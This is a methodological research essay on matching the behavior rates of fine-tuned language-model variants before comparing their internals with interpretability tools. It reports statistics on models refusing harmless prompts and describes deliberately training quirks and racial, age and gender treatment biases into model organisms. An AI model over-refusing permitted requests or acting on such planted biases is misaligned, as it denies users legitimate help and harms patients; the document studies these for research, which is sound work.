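- B: 0.95 × 10.0% + 0.03 × 90.0% = 12.2%

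A shows the quirk a fifth more often than B, even though their observed rates are equal. The gap between the true rates, in percentage points, grows with the observed rate. If both variants had an observed rate of 60%, the true rates would be 74% for A and 62% for B.

Subtracting the base rate solves only part of this problem. If the judge has the same error rates on the trained model and its base model, false alarms cancel, and the observed rise is the true rise multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This multiplier still differs between variants if the judge's sensitivity differs between them.

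Judges' accuracy varies with the style of writing. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) had people check an automatic judge of refusals. It was 87.5% to 95.0% accurate on standard Arabic, two dialects and noisy text, but only 77.5% accurate on Arabic written in Latin letters. Variants of one small model probably differ less in style than these kinds of text do. Still, Szablewski and colleagues validated their judge on reference responses, not the variants' own output, so its sensitivity for each variant is unknown.

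The remedy is to label some of each variant's responses by hand and correct each rate separately. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) does this for each side of several comparisons and finds that 48 labelled responses per side are too few for a precise correction. It also finds that if each side's rate could be off by five points, only the largest of three estimated differences (+2.3, +7.0 and −16.7 points) would be certain to keep its sign.

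Applying one correction to every variant would save labor, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this assumes the judge errs equally on all the models, which is in doubt here. Estimating sensitivity well also requires many labeled responses. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a classifier detected 61 of 70 positive cases, a sensitivity of 0.87 with a margin of roughly 8 percentage points either way. Finding 70 positive cases for a variant with a quirk rate of 15% would mean labeling about 470 randomly chosen responses.

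No correction can make a very weak judge's estimates reliable, because the denominator of the estimator approaches zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that detects only about a fifth of the defects in a commercial system. The paper's rough calculation is that if such a judge reports a rate of 10%, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. If the judge reports 0%, the true rate could be almost anything, so two variants that both score 0% may have very different true rates.

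Multiple-choice questions don't need a judge, since a program can read off the chosen letter. But a model can appear to show less of a behavior because its output is broken. In some of Wang and colleagues' DPO runs, the models chose the racially biased answer only 17% of the time, mostly because 70% of their responses contained no readable answer. Researchers should therefore report unreadable responses separately instead of counting them as normal behavior.

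### Refusal as two rates

Zbib and colleagues measure two refusal rates separately. H is the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses, and B is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. Developers want a high H and a low B. A model that refuses everything would score well on a single combined rate.

Two models that comply equally often with harmful requests can differ widely in how often they comply with harmless requests that sound harmful. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 256 unsafe requests, along with ordinary instructions. One copy learned from responses that open with a stock refusal and then explain the danger, and the other learned from the explanations alone. Both copies complied with 2% of the harmful requests in a standard test. On harmless requests that sound harmful, the copy trained with stock refusals complied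 39% of the time and the other 71%.

A simple model from signal detection theory shows how this can happen. Suppose that a language model gives each request a danger score and refuses if the score exceeds a threshold. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow normal distributions with the same spread, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

d = z(H) − z(B)

where z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. Kim and Kim's two models have H = 0.98. Counting every response that doesn't fully comply as a refusal, they have B = 0.61 and B = 0.29. This gives d = 1.8 for the model trained with stock refusals and d = 2.6 for the other, so the second separates the two kinds of request much better. Matching H leaves d free to vary, because a model with poor separation can reach the same H with a lower threshold. Yet how well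 a model separates harmful from harmless requests is probably what a researcher would hope to find in its internals.

Matching B alone has the same problem. Before any safety training by Zbib and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3-8B refused similar shares of harmless prompts (9.5% and 10.6%) but different shares of harmful ones (71.1% and 79.6%). When they trained ALLaM, an Arabic model, its B fell from 39.9% to 19.5% between two checkpoints while H stayed above 92%, so a researcher choosing by H alone could pick either checkpoint.

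Two models that match on both rates can still differ in what they do when they don't refuse. People examined 44 responses that did not effectively refuse harmful prompts. Only 25 were harmful, while 9 mixed refusal with compliance, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user toward something safe.

### Capability scores and pretraining loss

When the behavior to be matched is a capability, the score should come from a test of the capability whose internals are under study, because two models with the same average over many tests may differ on each one. Kim and Kim's two Llama models average 54.1% and 53.3% over six benchmarks, which Kim and Kim call a negligible difference, but the models score 52.3% and 46.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The corresponding Mistral models have averages within a point of each other and MMLU scores more than four points apart.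 A model that does well on MMLU may also do poorly on other tasks. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) tested a collection of model organisms on a broader set of tasks. Most did well on MMLU, but none came close to its base model on the full set.

Scores are least informative near the ends of their range. Models with accuracies of 99.0% and 99.5% look almost the same, although the first makes twice as many mistakes. If both reach 100%, a harder test might still show a large gap. At the bottom, guessing inflates the scores. OLMo2-1B scores 38.6% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Wang and colleagues measured 35.5% for one of that model's Italian food variants. The variant has 92% of the base model's score, but only 77% of its margin over guessing.

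Researchers can also create a ceiling when they process scores. Wang and colleagues divide each model's score by its base model's and cap the result at 1. The integrated DPO variants for submarines and cakes scored 42.8% and 39.3% on MMLU, both above the base model, so both receive a 1. Wang and colleagues returned to raw scores for some later analyses because the cap had made so many models equal.

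Pretraining loss has no such ceiling. It is the average surprise of a model at each token of a text that it did not train on:

L = −(1/N) Σ log π(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens, and π is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The loss changes whenever these probabilities change, so it can distinguish models that answer the same test questions correctly. It is a natural choice for matching models that differ in their original training, for example by comparing them at the checkpoints where they reach a given loss.

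Models can be compared by loss per token only if they are tested on the same texts and divide them into tokens the same way. OLMo and Gemma use different tokens, so a researcher would have to divide each model's total loss by the number of bytes in the text. Loss is also a poor measure for comparing fine-tuning methods. Training on chat can raise a model's loss on web pages without making it less capable, while training on synthetic documents mixed with web pages maintains the model's ability to predict web pages.

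## Bringing the models to the same rate

Once a researcher can measure the behavior, she has to retrain, adjust or select models until their rates match. Each method also changes something other than the rate.

### Tuning the dose against a reference variant

The most direct approach is to pick one variant as the reference and retrain the others, with more or less data or a different learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), until they match it. Szablewski and colleagues matched their variants to the integrated DPO variant. This saved compute because tuning requires repeated runs, and an integrated run took about four hours on four GPUs, while a post-hoc run took about half an hour on one.

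They tuned the dose on one set of held-out trigger prompts (the validation set) and reported rates on another (the test set). A dose may give the right rate on the validation prompts partly by luck, so the match tends to be less close on new prompts. For example, OLMo's two document-trained cake variants had test rates of 24.4% and 23.4%, compared with 30.6% for the reference.

Doses that match the variants' rates in one run may also fail to match them in the next. When the team retrained the cake variants with the same doses but the data in a different order, the mixed DPO variant fell from 29.7% to 24.1% and the integrated variant rose from 30.6% to 33.6%, widening the gap between them from 0.9 points to 9.5. Each rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so measurement error probably explains only part of the change.

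### Choosing a checkpoint

A single training run can supply many candidates. The researcher saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training, then measures the behavior of each and keeps the one closest to the target.

A researcher has to measure the behavior itself, because choosing by loss on held-out data can lead to a different checkpoint. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports this for agents trained with SFT to answer questions. In 10 of 11 runs, the loss was lowest after the first pass through the data, but the checkpoint that answered the most questions correctly always came from the third pass or later. Even with 3,000 test questions, neighboring checkpoints often differed by less than their margins of error. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore recommends committing to a checkpoint before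 evaluating it on fresh examples.

*Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) matches an SFT checkpoint and an RL checkpoint of a small math model on accuracy. The checkpoints solved 191 and 188 of 256 grade-school problems, a gap of 1.2 percentage points, within the paper's limit of 3. The RL training started from an SFT model, so the two may share internals simply because one inherited them. The pair can show what RL adds after SFT, but not how the two methods would differ if each started from the base model.

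The choice of RL checkpoint may matter a lot. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) lists, for each checkpoint, the 50 internal features that most distinguish the trained model from its base. The SFT model's list stayed much the same throughout training, but the RL model's lists at adjacent checkpoints shared almost no features. Two adjacent RL checkpoints could therefore both match an SFT model's rate and still lead to different conclusions about which features RL creates. Comparing the SFT model with several RL checkpoints would reveal this problem.

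A checkpoint from the middle of a run also differs from the end of a shorter run, because most training schedules gradually lower the learning rate. One of Szablewski and colleagues' distilled students stopped after 252 of 526 scheduled steps, when its scheduled learning rate was still about 60% of its peak. A run planned to last 252 steps would have ended at a much lower learning rate, and its internals might differ from this student's even at the same quirk rate.

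### Keeping the models that pass a threshold

Wang and colleagues trained their medical models with a range of learning rates and training lengths, using three random seeds for each combination. Of 603 candidates, 163 passed their thresholds for trigger and control cases.

A threshold sets only a minimum. Models with rates of 62% and 95% both pass a threshold of 60%, so the average rate among the passing models can differ between methods. Each measured rate is also imprecise because it comes from only 50 questions. A model with a true rate of 55% would score 60% or more a little over a quarter of the time.

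The share of models that pass differs between methods too. For the race bias, 14 of 18 DPO models passed, but only 3 of 18 models trained with SFT on a mixture of medical and chat data. Those three may be unusual runs of their method, so selecting them may bias the comparison.

To get DPO past the threshold, Wang and colleagues had to change the method itself. Under plain DPO, both responses in a pair can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls further. They added a term that directly makes the preferred response more probable, as SFT does:

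L = L_DPO − α log π(y⁺|x), with α = 0.5

With this term, DPO passed for the race bias at five of the six settings tested, and without it, DPO passed at none. The DPO models are therefore partly SFT models, so comparing them with the pure SFT models may understate how much the two methods differ.

### Scaling the fine-tuning back toward the base model

If a model shows the behavior too often, the researcher can undo part of its training by averaging its weights with those of the base model:

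W = (1 − q) W_base + q W_tuned

This is the base model at q = 0 and the fully trained model at q = 1. Wang and colleagues trained adapters, small sets of extra weights whose effect is added to the unchanged base model, so they could get the same result by multiplying the adapter's effect by q. Changing q requires no retraining, so a researcher can try many values to get close to the target rate.

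They traced the effect for one DPO model with the age bias, which chose aggressive treatment for young patients in 72% of cases at q = 1. The rate stayed at 74% to 76% down to q = 0.8, and fell below the 60% threshold only at q = 0.6 and lower. The initial rise means little, because 72% and 76% differ by two questions out of 50. Over the whole range of q, accuracy on general medical questions recovered from 0.82 to 0.97 of the base model's, so at q = 0.8 the model had made only part of this gain. The race and gender models had lost little accuracy, and scaling back improved it little.

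A simple model shows why the rate can hold steady at first. Suppose the log-odds of the biased answer rise linearly with q, from −3 in the base model to +3 in the trained one. The probability of that answer is then 95% at q = 1, 86% at q = 0.8, 65% at q = 0.6 and 5% at q = 0. It falls by 9 points when q drops from 1 to 0.8 and by 21 points when q drops from 0.8 to 0.6.

At q = 0.8, the change in the weights is exactly 20% smaller than at q = 1, and the average change in the activations is probably smaller by a similar proportion, even if the behavior has hardly changed. Many diffing tools work on that change in activations, so they might give different results for a model scaled back to a rate of 60% and a model trained for less time to reach the same rate.

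Scaling back with q between 0 and 1 normally only lowers a rate, so the target has to be the lowest rate among the variants. The variants also need to share a starting point, but the integrated and post-hoc variants in the Lottery suite don't. Scaling an integrated variant back to its starting point would remove the ordinary DPO training along with the quirk.

### Distilling from a matched teacher

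A student that imitates its teacher well should show the quirk at roughly the teacher's rate. In the Lottery suite, Szablewski and colleagues sampled one answer from each teacher for every training prompt and kept it whether or not it showed the quirk. If a teacher had a 30% rate, roughly 30% of its student's training answers to trigger prompts therefore showed the quirk.

The transcripts used for ordinary SFT, by contrast, were chosen to show the quirk every time. A model trained on them reaches 30% only because its training is short, and more training would probably push the rate higher. A student that imitated the teacher perfectly would stay at 30% however long it trained. The two models' internals may therefore differ because the student has learned to show the quirk occasionally, while the transcript model has partly learned to show it always.

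In practice, students don't imitate their teachers perfectly, so the team still tuned each student's learning rate and stopping point. They accepted a checkpoint if its rate on the validation prompts was within one standard error of the teacher's and its control rate was below 1.5%. The match was looser on the test prompts, where 18 of the 20 submarine students whose teachers were trained with DPO or on transcripts had lower rates than their teachers. The average shortfall across all 20 was 3.3 points, and the largest was 10.6. If the search stopped at the first acceptable checkpoint as the rate rose, students would tend to end up at the bottom of the accepted range, which could explain some of the shortfall.

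Distillation can also help separate the effect of a training algorithm from the effect of the text the trained model produces. *RL's Razor* (2025) examines how much a model forgets while learning a new task. Models usually forget less under RL than under SFT, but a student trained with SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model showed the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as its teacher. RL's advantage in that experiment therefore came from the outputs the model learned to produce, and SFT could reproduce it. A similar experiment could test whether a difference in internals depends on the algorithm, although distillation often makes a quirk harder for tools to find.

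### Prompting instead of training

An instruction can produce the behavior without any training. Szablewski and colleagues wrote one for each combination of quirk and base model. They tried several wordings on the validation prompts and, among those that reached the right range, chose the one with the lowest control rate. Five of the six prompted models came within 2.8 percentage points of the corresponding integrated DPO variant. The sixth, Gemma with the submarine instruction, reached 62.5%, compared with 77.5% for its DPO variant.

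Instructions give only rough control over a rate. With an instruction to give an Italian food option "roughly one time in five at most", OLMo's rate was 9.7%. The instructions also affected unrelated answers. Control rates ranged from 1.5% to 12.5%, compared with at most 1.0% for the trained variants in the main analysis, even though some instructions list at length the situations where they do not apply.

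Prompting also makes the internals hard to compare, because it leaves the weights unchanged and adds the instruction to the text the model processes. A tool that identifies the quirk may be detecting the instruction rather than a disposition of the model. Szablewski and colleagues left prompted models out of their main results, and removed the instruction from the data before training student models on the prompted models' answers.

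### Equal rates from unequal doses

Training methods teach a quirk at different speeds. To bring them to the same rate, a researcher has to give the slower ones a larger dose, so she removes a difference in behavior by introducing a difference in training. The OLMo cake variants show how large it can be:

| Variant | Examples seen | Training steps | Steps × learning rate, relative to the smallest | Quirk rate |
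|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 378,301 | 2,955 | 12.3 | 30.6% |
| Mixed DPO | 13,504 | 844 | 14.1 | 29.7% |
| Unmixed DPO | 2,688 | 168 | 2.8 | 28.5% |
| Mixed transcripts | 6,720 | 420 | 7.0 | 29.0% |
| Unmixed transcripts | 3,584 | 224 | 3.7 | 30.6% |
| Mixed documents | 1,440 | 90 | 1.5 | 24.4% |
| Unmixed documents | 960 | 60 | 1.0 | 23.4% |

The integrated variant saw 394 times as many examples as the one trained on unmixed documents. This ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because only about 2.4% of the integrated variant's examples concern cakes and the post-hoc variants start from a model that has already been through ordinary DPO. Steps multiplied by learning rate gives a crude measure of how far training could have moved the weights, and the largest value is 14 times the smallest. This measure ignores changes in the learning rate during a run.

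The post-hoc variants are easier to compare because they share a starting point, a learning rate and a batch size (the number of examples per step). Unmixed DPO still needed 2.8 times as many examples as training on unmixed documents, though its final rate was also about 5 points higher. If an activation oracle reads one of these variants better than the other, the cause could be the type of data, the training objective or the extra steps.

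The imbalance can also affect comparisons within a single method. Mixed and unmixed DPO are supposed to differ only in the mixing, but for the Italian food quirk on OLMo, the mixed variant was trained on 128 quirk examples and 128 unrelated ones, in batches of 16. The unmixed variant was trained on 2,560 quirk examples in batches of 128, at a tenth of the learning rate. Their quirk rates were close, at 12.9% and 14.5%, but a difference in their internals could come from the learning rate or the batch size as easily as from the mixing.

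A researcher can't equalize both the rate and the dose unless the two methods learn at the same speed. But she can report the doses next to the rates and add a second comparison at equal dose. If the methods differ in the same direction in both comparisons, neither the unequal doses nor the unequal rates can easily account for the whole result.

### Comparing the methods at several rates

A more informative option is to train models with each method at several doses and plot the internal measure against the behavior rate. This gives a curve for each method, and the researcher can compare the curves at any rate they both cover.

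Suppose that method A learns quickly and method B slowly, and that a researcher applies an activation oracle to models trained at different doses:

| Method | Examples | Behavior rate | Oracle success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 10% | 20% |
| A | 500 | 30% | 32% |
| A | 1,000 | 50% | 38% |
| A | 2,000 | 70% | 40% |
| B | 1,000 | 20% | 12% |
| B | 4,000 | 40% | 30% |
| B | 16,000 | 60% | 50% |

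To compare the methods at a rate of 30%, she estimates B's success by drawing a straight line between its results at 20% and 40%. The midpoint is (12 + 30) / 2 = 21%, against 32% for A. At a rate of 60%, A's estimated success is (38 + 40) / 2 = 39%, against 50% for B.

The curves cross at a behavior rate of about 47%. At 40%, A has a success rate of 35% and B of 30%. For each further point of behavior, A's success rate rises by 0.3 points and B's by 1, so B catches up after 5 / 0.7 = 7.1 points. A study that matched the models only at 30% would find A's models easier to read, and one that matched them only at 60% would find B's easier, so neither could reveal the reversal.

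The comparison covers only rates from 20% to 60%, where the researcher has results above and below each rate for both methods. Each point should be the average of all runs at its dose, because sorting individual runs by rate would bring back selection bias. Scaling one trained model back by different amounts also produces a curve and takes less compute, but that curve shows the effect of q rather than the dose, so it may differ from the curve across doses.

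*RL's Razor* uses this approach to study forgetting. It plots how much RL and SFT models forget against how well they do on the new task, and RL forgets less at comparable performance. The comparison also depends on the choice of horizontal axis. In a small experiment with images of digits, the methods differed at equal accuracy, but their results fell on a single curve when forgetting was plotted against how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the base model's.

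Even when curves don't cross, the size of an effect can depend on the match point. In *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026) trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and report their confidence. They adjusted the contrast of clearer and noisier images until the networks were 55% accurate on both, matching performance by changing the test rather than the training. The networks were more confident about one set of images than the other, and this gap grew with the number of digits they had to tell apart. The gap also grew when accuracy was matched at 65% and 75%, but about half as much at 75% as at 65%. The study measured reported confidence, not internals, but a comparison of internals at a single match point could miss the same kind of change.

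They also found that no single accuracy was fair to all their networks. An accuracy of 55% is barely better than guessing for a network that tells two digits apart, but halfway between guessing and perfection for one that tells ten apart. They therefore ran another version in which every network was halfway between guessing and perfection, although this made their plain accuracies unequal. The gap grew in this version too.

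The Lottery suite has only one target rate for each combination of quirk and base model. Quirks with higher rates seemed easier to detect, but quirks such as submarines and cakes also differ in many other ways. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the QER within a family, and suggest training each family at several matched levels.

Going by past running times, two more levels for all three quirks and both base models would take 72 post-hoc runs, or about 36 GPU-hours, and 12 integrated runs, or about 192 GPU-hours on faster chips. Neither figure includes the trial runs needed to find the right doses. The team estimates that the whole project used the same amount of time, 192 GPU-hours, on the faster chips.

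## Testing whether the match is close enough

Two models' measured rates are almost never identical, and even when they are, the models can differ in their true rates, meaning their rates on an unlimited supply of similar prompts. The researcher has to decide how large a true gap she can tolerate and then show that the gap is smaller than that.

Poor measurement makes it easier for two models to pass a common test of matching, which is to call them matched if a standard significance test finds no significant difference. This is because a gap counts as significant only if it is large compared with the measurement error. Suppose two models show a quirk on about 30% of prompts. With 435 prompts per model, a gap has to exceed about 6 percentage points to be significant. With 50 prompts per model, it has to exceed about 18, so rates of 24% and 40% would count as a match.

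Researchers often treat a nonsignificant difference as evidence of no difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the conclusion on a nonsignificant result. Some researchers who match groups in observational studies raise the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.15 or 0.2 so that the test detects smaller imbalances. *Randomization Tests to Assess Covariate Balance When Designing and Analyzing Matched Datasets* (2018) describes a more thorough remedy from Hartman and Hidalgo, which is to reverse the test so that the groups count as different until the data show otherwise.

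### How an equivalence test works

In an equivalence test, the researcher assumes that the true rates differ by at least some margin m and looks for evidence against this. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests (TOST). If d is the observed gap and SE its standard error, the models pass if

(d + m) / SE > 1.645 and (d − m) / SE < −1.645

The first inequality rules out a true gap of −m or lower, and the second rules out a gap of +m or higher. Each test has a 5% error rate. The true gap can't lie beyond both limits at once, so the risk of wrongly declaring a match is at most 5%. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, must lie entirely between −m and +m.

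For two models with rates near 30%, each tested on 435 independent prompts,

SE = √(2 × 0.30 × 0.70 / 435) = 0.031, or 3.1 points

The 90% interval therefore extends 5.1 points to either side of the observed gap. With a margin of ±6 points, the models pass only if the observed gap is under about 0.9 points. Two models with equal true rates would pass less than a quarter of the time.

Failing an equivalence test doesn't show that the models differ. Lakens recommends reading it alongside a standard significance test, which gives four possible results. The models may be equivalent, different, or both, which happens when a very precise measurement detects a real gap that is too small to matter. The data may also be too imprecise to support either conclusion.

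### How many prompts the test needs

For two models with the same true rate p, the number of independent prompts per model is

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.28)² / m²

The 1.28 gives the models an 80% chance of passing (80% power) if their true rates are equal. At a rate of 30%, the test needs about 4,000 prompts per model for a margin of ±3 points and about 1,000 for ±6. It needs more prompts if the true rates differ slightly. For example, a true gap of 1 point raises the requirement for ±3 to about 6,500.

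If the researcher runs out of held-out prompts, she can sample several responses to each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. Sampling four responses per prompt instead of one halves the variance of the model's average score. Even unlimited sampling would remove only two-thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts.

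Similar prompts also provide less information than the formula assumes. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large when he accounted for the grouping. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote six paraphrases of each question and counted all six as one independent unit.

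### Using the same prompts for both models

The numbers improve if both models answer the same prompts. A question about naval strategy will bring up submarines in almost any model, so an unusually large share of such questions raises both rates and largely cancels in the difference. For a small gap, the standard error is then approximately

SE = √(D / n)

where D is the share of prompts on which one model shows the quirk and the other does not. If two models with rates of 30% respond independently, D is 42% and the standard error is 3.1 points, as before. The more often they agree, the smaller it gets.

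Wang (2025) compared over 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that the standard error of a difference on shared questions is usually about the same as that of one model's score. At a rate of 30%, this corresponds to a D of 21%. With that D, the standard error on 435 prompts falls to 2.2 points, so the models pass a ±6 margin if the observed gap is under about 2.4 points. The required number of prompts halves, to about 2,000 for a ±3 margin and 500 for a ±6 margin.

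Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, and the results may differ for quirks. If a model has the same 30% chance of bringing up submarines on every prompt, giving both models the same prompts doesn't make the comparison more precise. The researcher should therefore count the disagreements between the models. If most come from random sampling, averaging several responses per prompt makes the comparison much more precise. In Wang's example of 164 programming problems, using the same problems for both models reduced the standard error of the difference from 6 points to 4, and also averaging over many responses reduced it to 1 or 2.

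Models with nearly equal scores can differ on many individual problems. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) tested two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 math problems. Their scores were 0.58 points apart, but on 17.7% of the problems only one of them was right. Singh calculates that it would take 2,730 problems to show that the scores are within 2 points of each other. With that many, two equal models would have only a 60% chance of passing, because his formula uses 0.84 where Lakens uses 1.28. With 1.28, the test needs about 3,800 problems.

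Kaplan adds a check of the whole procedure, which is to sample the same model twice and compare the two sets of responses as if they came from different models. The difference should average zero, and its spread shows how large a gap noise alone can produce.

### Choosing the tolerance

The choice of margin can decide the result. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) compares 15 pairs of conditions in an experiment on AI math tutors, with 530 cases per condition. Only three pairs are equivalent within ±5 points, but all 15 are equivalent within ±10. A researcher can nearly always find a margin that her models pass once she has seen the data, so she should set the margin first. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance.

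When there is no other basis for choosing a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the available sample has enough power to test. For 435 independent prompts and a rate of 30%, that would be about ±9 points. This is a poor way to choose a margin for matching, because the harm done by a 9-point gap doesn't depend on how many prompts the researcher used.

It is better to judge the match by how large a gap would be needed to explain the final result. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives the example of a drug that halves the force of a muscle. Acidification might be the cause, but the pH would have to change by about 0.3 to have that effect. If the researchers can show that it changed by less than 0.1, acidification is not a sufficient explanation. Similarly, if a 6-point gap in behavior adds 3 points to a tool's score, it could explain all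 of a 3-point difference between the methods' scores, but only a tenth of a 30-point difference.

The researcher also has to choose between an absolute tolerance, in percentage points, and a relative one, as a ratio of the rates. A difference of six points is small relative to a rate of 80% but is half of a rate of 12%. Drug regulators use a relative tolerance when they compare two versions of a medicine. Tomek and colleagues explain that the 90% interval for the ratio of the two drugs' average measurements has to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. But a relative tolerance can be too loose at high rates. Under those limits, a model with a rate of 64% could count as a match for one with a rate of 80%. For a rare quirk, it makes sense to require both tolerances.

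### Checking the Lottery suite's rates

Most observed rates in the Lottery suite fall within 6 points of the integrated DPO variant's, but this doesn't establish that the true rates are that close. The table shows the results of both tests for the OLMo variants in the suite's main analysis, assuming that different variants' responses are independent. The last column shows how many variants would pass the equivalence test if Wang's rule of thumb for shared prompts held for quirks.

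| Quirk | Variants compared with the reference | Equivalent within ±6 points | Significantly different | Undetermined | Equivalent under Wang's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Italian food | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Submarines | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The two variants that differ are the document-trained cake models. Most of the uncertainty about the others comes from the number of prompts. All variants of a quirk answered the same 435 prompts, so counting how often each variant disagrees with the reference could settle several of the undetermined cases without new training.

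Italian food does best in the table because a low rate has a smaller standard error, but its match is the weakest in relative terms. The OLMo variants' rates range from 9.2% to 14.5%, a gap of 5.3 points with a standard error of 2.2. Part of that gap is probably noise, since the highest and lowest of seven independent measurements would differ by about 4 points on average even if the true rates were equal. But if the measured rates are accurate, training raised the rate from the base model's 3.0% by 11.5 points in one variant and 6.2 in another, nearly a twofold difference. Under the drug regulators' rule, two Italian-food variants would fail even with identical observed rates, because the interval for their ratio would run from about 0.73 to 1.36. Passing would require roughly 2,600 independent prompts per model.

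A band around a reference also allows larger gaps between the other variants. If one variant is 6 points above the reference and another is 6 points below it, they are 12 points apart. The extra set of submarine models that Szablewski and colleagues trained on wholly synthetic data comes close to this case. The integrated variant has a rate of 73.6%, unmixed DPO 80.7% and mixed transcripts 67.8%, so the last two are 12.9 points apart. A comparison of two post-hoc methods therefore needs a direct test of that pair.

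Some of the synthetic models also show the quirk at a different rate from their counterparts trained on the original data. For mixed transcript training, the rate is 76.6% with the original data and 67.8% with the synthetic data, a gap of nearly three standard errors, so that pair can't isolate the effect of the data source. But two of the five synthetic models show the quirk more often than their counterparts, so unequal rates probably don't explain the tools' lower scores on the synthetic models as a group.

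### Why matched models drift apart on new prompts

A result selected for being unusual tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. This is called regression to the mean, and it affects any model that a researcher selects using a noisy measurement.

Suppose that method A's candidate models have true rates averaging 35% and method B's have rates averaging 25%, both with a standard deviation of 3 points. The researcher measures them on validation prompts with a standard error of 2.2 points and picks one model from each method that scores exactly 30%. A's model scored below its method's average, partly because its true rate is low and partly because of bad luck on those prompts. The share of the deviation that is real is, on average,

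3² / (3² + 2.2²) = 0.65

A's model therefore has an expected true rate of 35 − 0.65 × 5 = 31.8%, and B's has 25 + 0.65 × 5 = 28.3%. The two models matched exactly on the validation prompts but should differ by about 3.5 points on new ones.

The same effect can occur when health researchers match groups on earlier outcomes. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* explains that this matching reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others.

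Szablewski and colleagues selected their distilled students by validation rate. On the test prompts, one submarine student reached 64.6% against a target of 77.5%. This 12.9-point miss is the largest among 96 students, so it probably includes an unusual amount of bad luck. Selecting on noisy measurements also makes such misses more likely.

Chance variation between training runs has a similar effect. For example, the gap between the mixed and integrated DPO cake variants widened after retraining. Averaged over all three data orderings, the gap is 5.8 points, with a 90% interval from roughly 0 to 11. Even if the original two models count as matched, the two training recipes do not. The sample size for a claim about recipes is the number of training runs, so testing more prompts can't make up for having only three runs.

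The researcher can reduce the part of the drift that comes from measurement by testing candidates on more validation prompts. She can also fit a smooth curve to the rates at several doses and use it to choose the dose, so that her choice doesn't depend on one lucky measurement. The final test needs prompts that were not used for tuning. If the models fail it and she tunes them again, she needs a new set of prompts for the next test.

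### Carrying the remaining gap into the comparison

Some gap in behavior will remain, and the researcher can work out how much of the final result it might explain. Suppose a tool scores 12 points higher on the Italian-food variant with a rate of 14.5% than on the one with 9.2%, and the 90% interval for the gap in behavior is 1.7 to 8.9 points. Even at the upper end, the tool's score would have to rise by 12 / 8.9 = 1.3 points per point of behavior for the gap to explain the whole difference. If the score rises by only 0.5 points per point of behavior across several doses of one method, the gap explains at most about 4.5 of the 12 points.

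She can also subtract the estimated contribution:

adjusted difference = difference in score − slope × gap in rate

With a slope of 0.5 and a gap of 5.3, this gives 12 − 2.7 = 9.3 points. The adjusted difference is less certain than the original one because the slope and the gap are both estimates. If the three standard errors are 4 points for the score, 0.2 for the slope and 2.2 points for the gap, and the errors are independent, then

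SE = √(4² + (0.5 × 2.2)² + (5.3 × 0.2)²) = 4.3

The correction assumes that the slope is the same for both training methods and roughly constant over the range. A constant slope is doubtful for rare quirks. If a tool's score were proportional to the rise over the base model, the variant with the larger rise would score nearly twice as high for that reason alone, so the researcher should repeat the calculation on that scale.

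The direction of the remaining gap in behavior also matters. If scores rise with the behavior, but the variant with the lower rate scores higher, then the gap can't have produced the difference in scores and has probably made it look smaller than it is.

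## What equal rates leave unequal

A behavior rate measures a single behavior, averaged over many prompts. Two models with equal rates may show the behavior on different prompts, and training may have damaged one of them in ways the rate doesn't measure.

### Agreement prompt by prompt

Suppose that two models each mention submarines in 30% of their answers to military prompts. If they do so on the same prompts, they agree on 100% of prompts. If they never do so on the same prompt, they agree only on the 40% of prompts where neither mentions submarines. Two models that mention submarines independently and at random would agree on

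0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 58%

of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which also serves to check judges, corrects for this chance agreement:

- Same prompts: κ = (1.00 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 1
- No shared prompts: κ = (0.40 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = −0.43

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used kappa in this way to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people, and called it error consistency. Its premise is that systems with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes. When kappa is low, two variants with the same quirk may have different triggers. For example, one might bring up submarines whenever a prompt involves ships, and the other whenever it involves modern weapons. A difference in their internals could then reflect the different triggers rather than different ways of representing the quirk.

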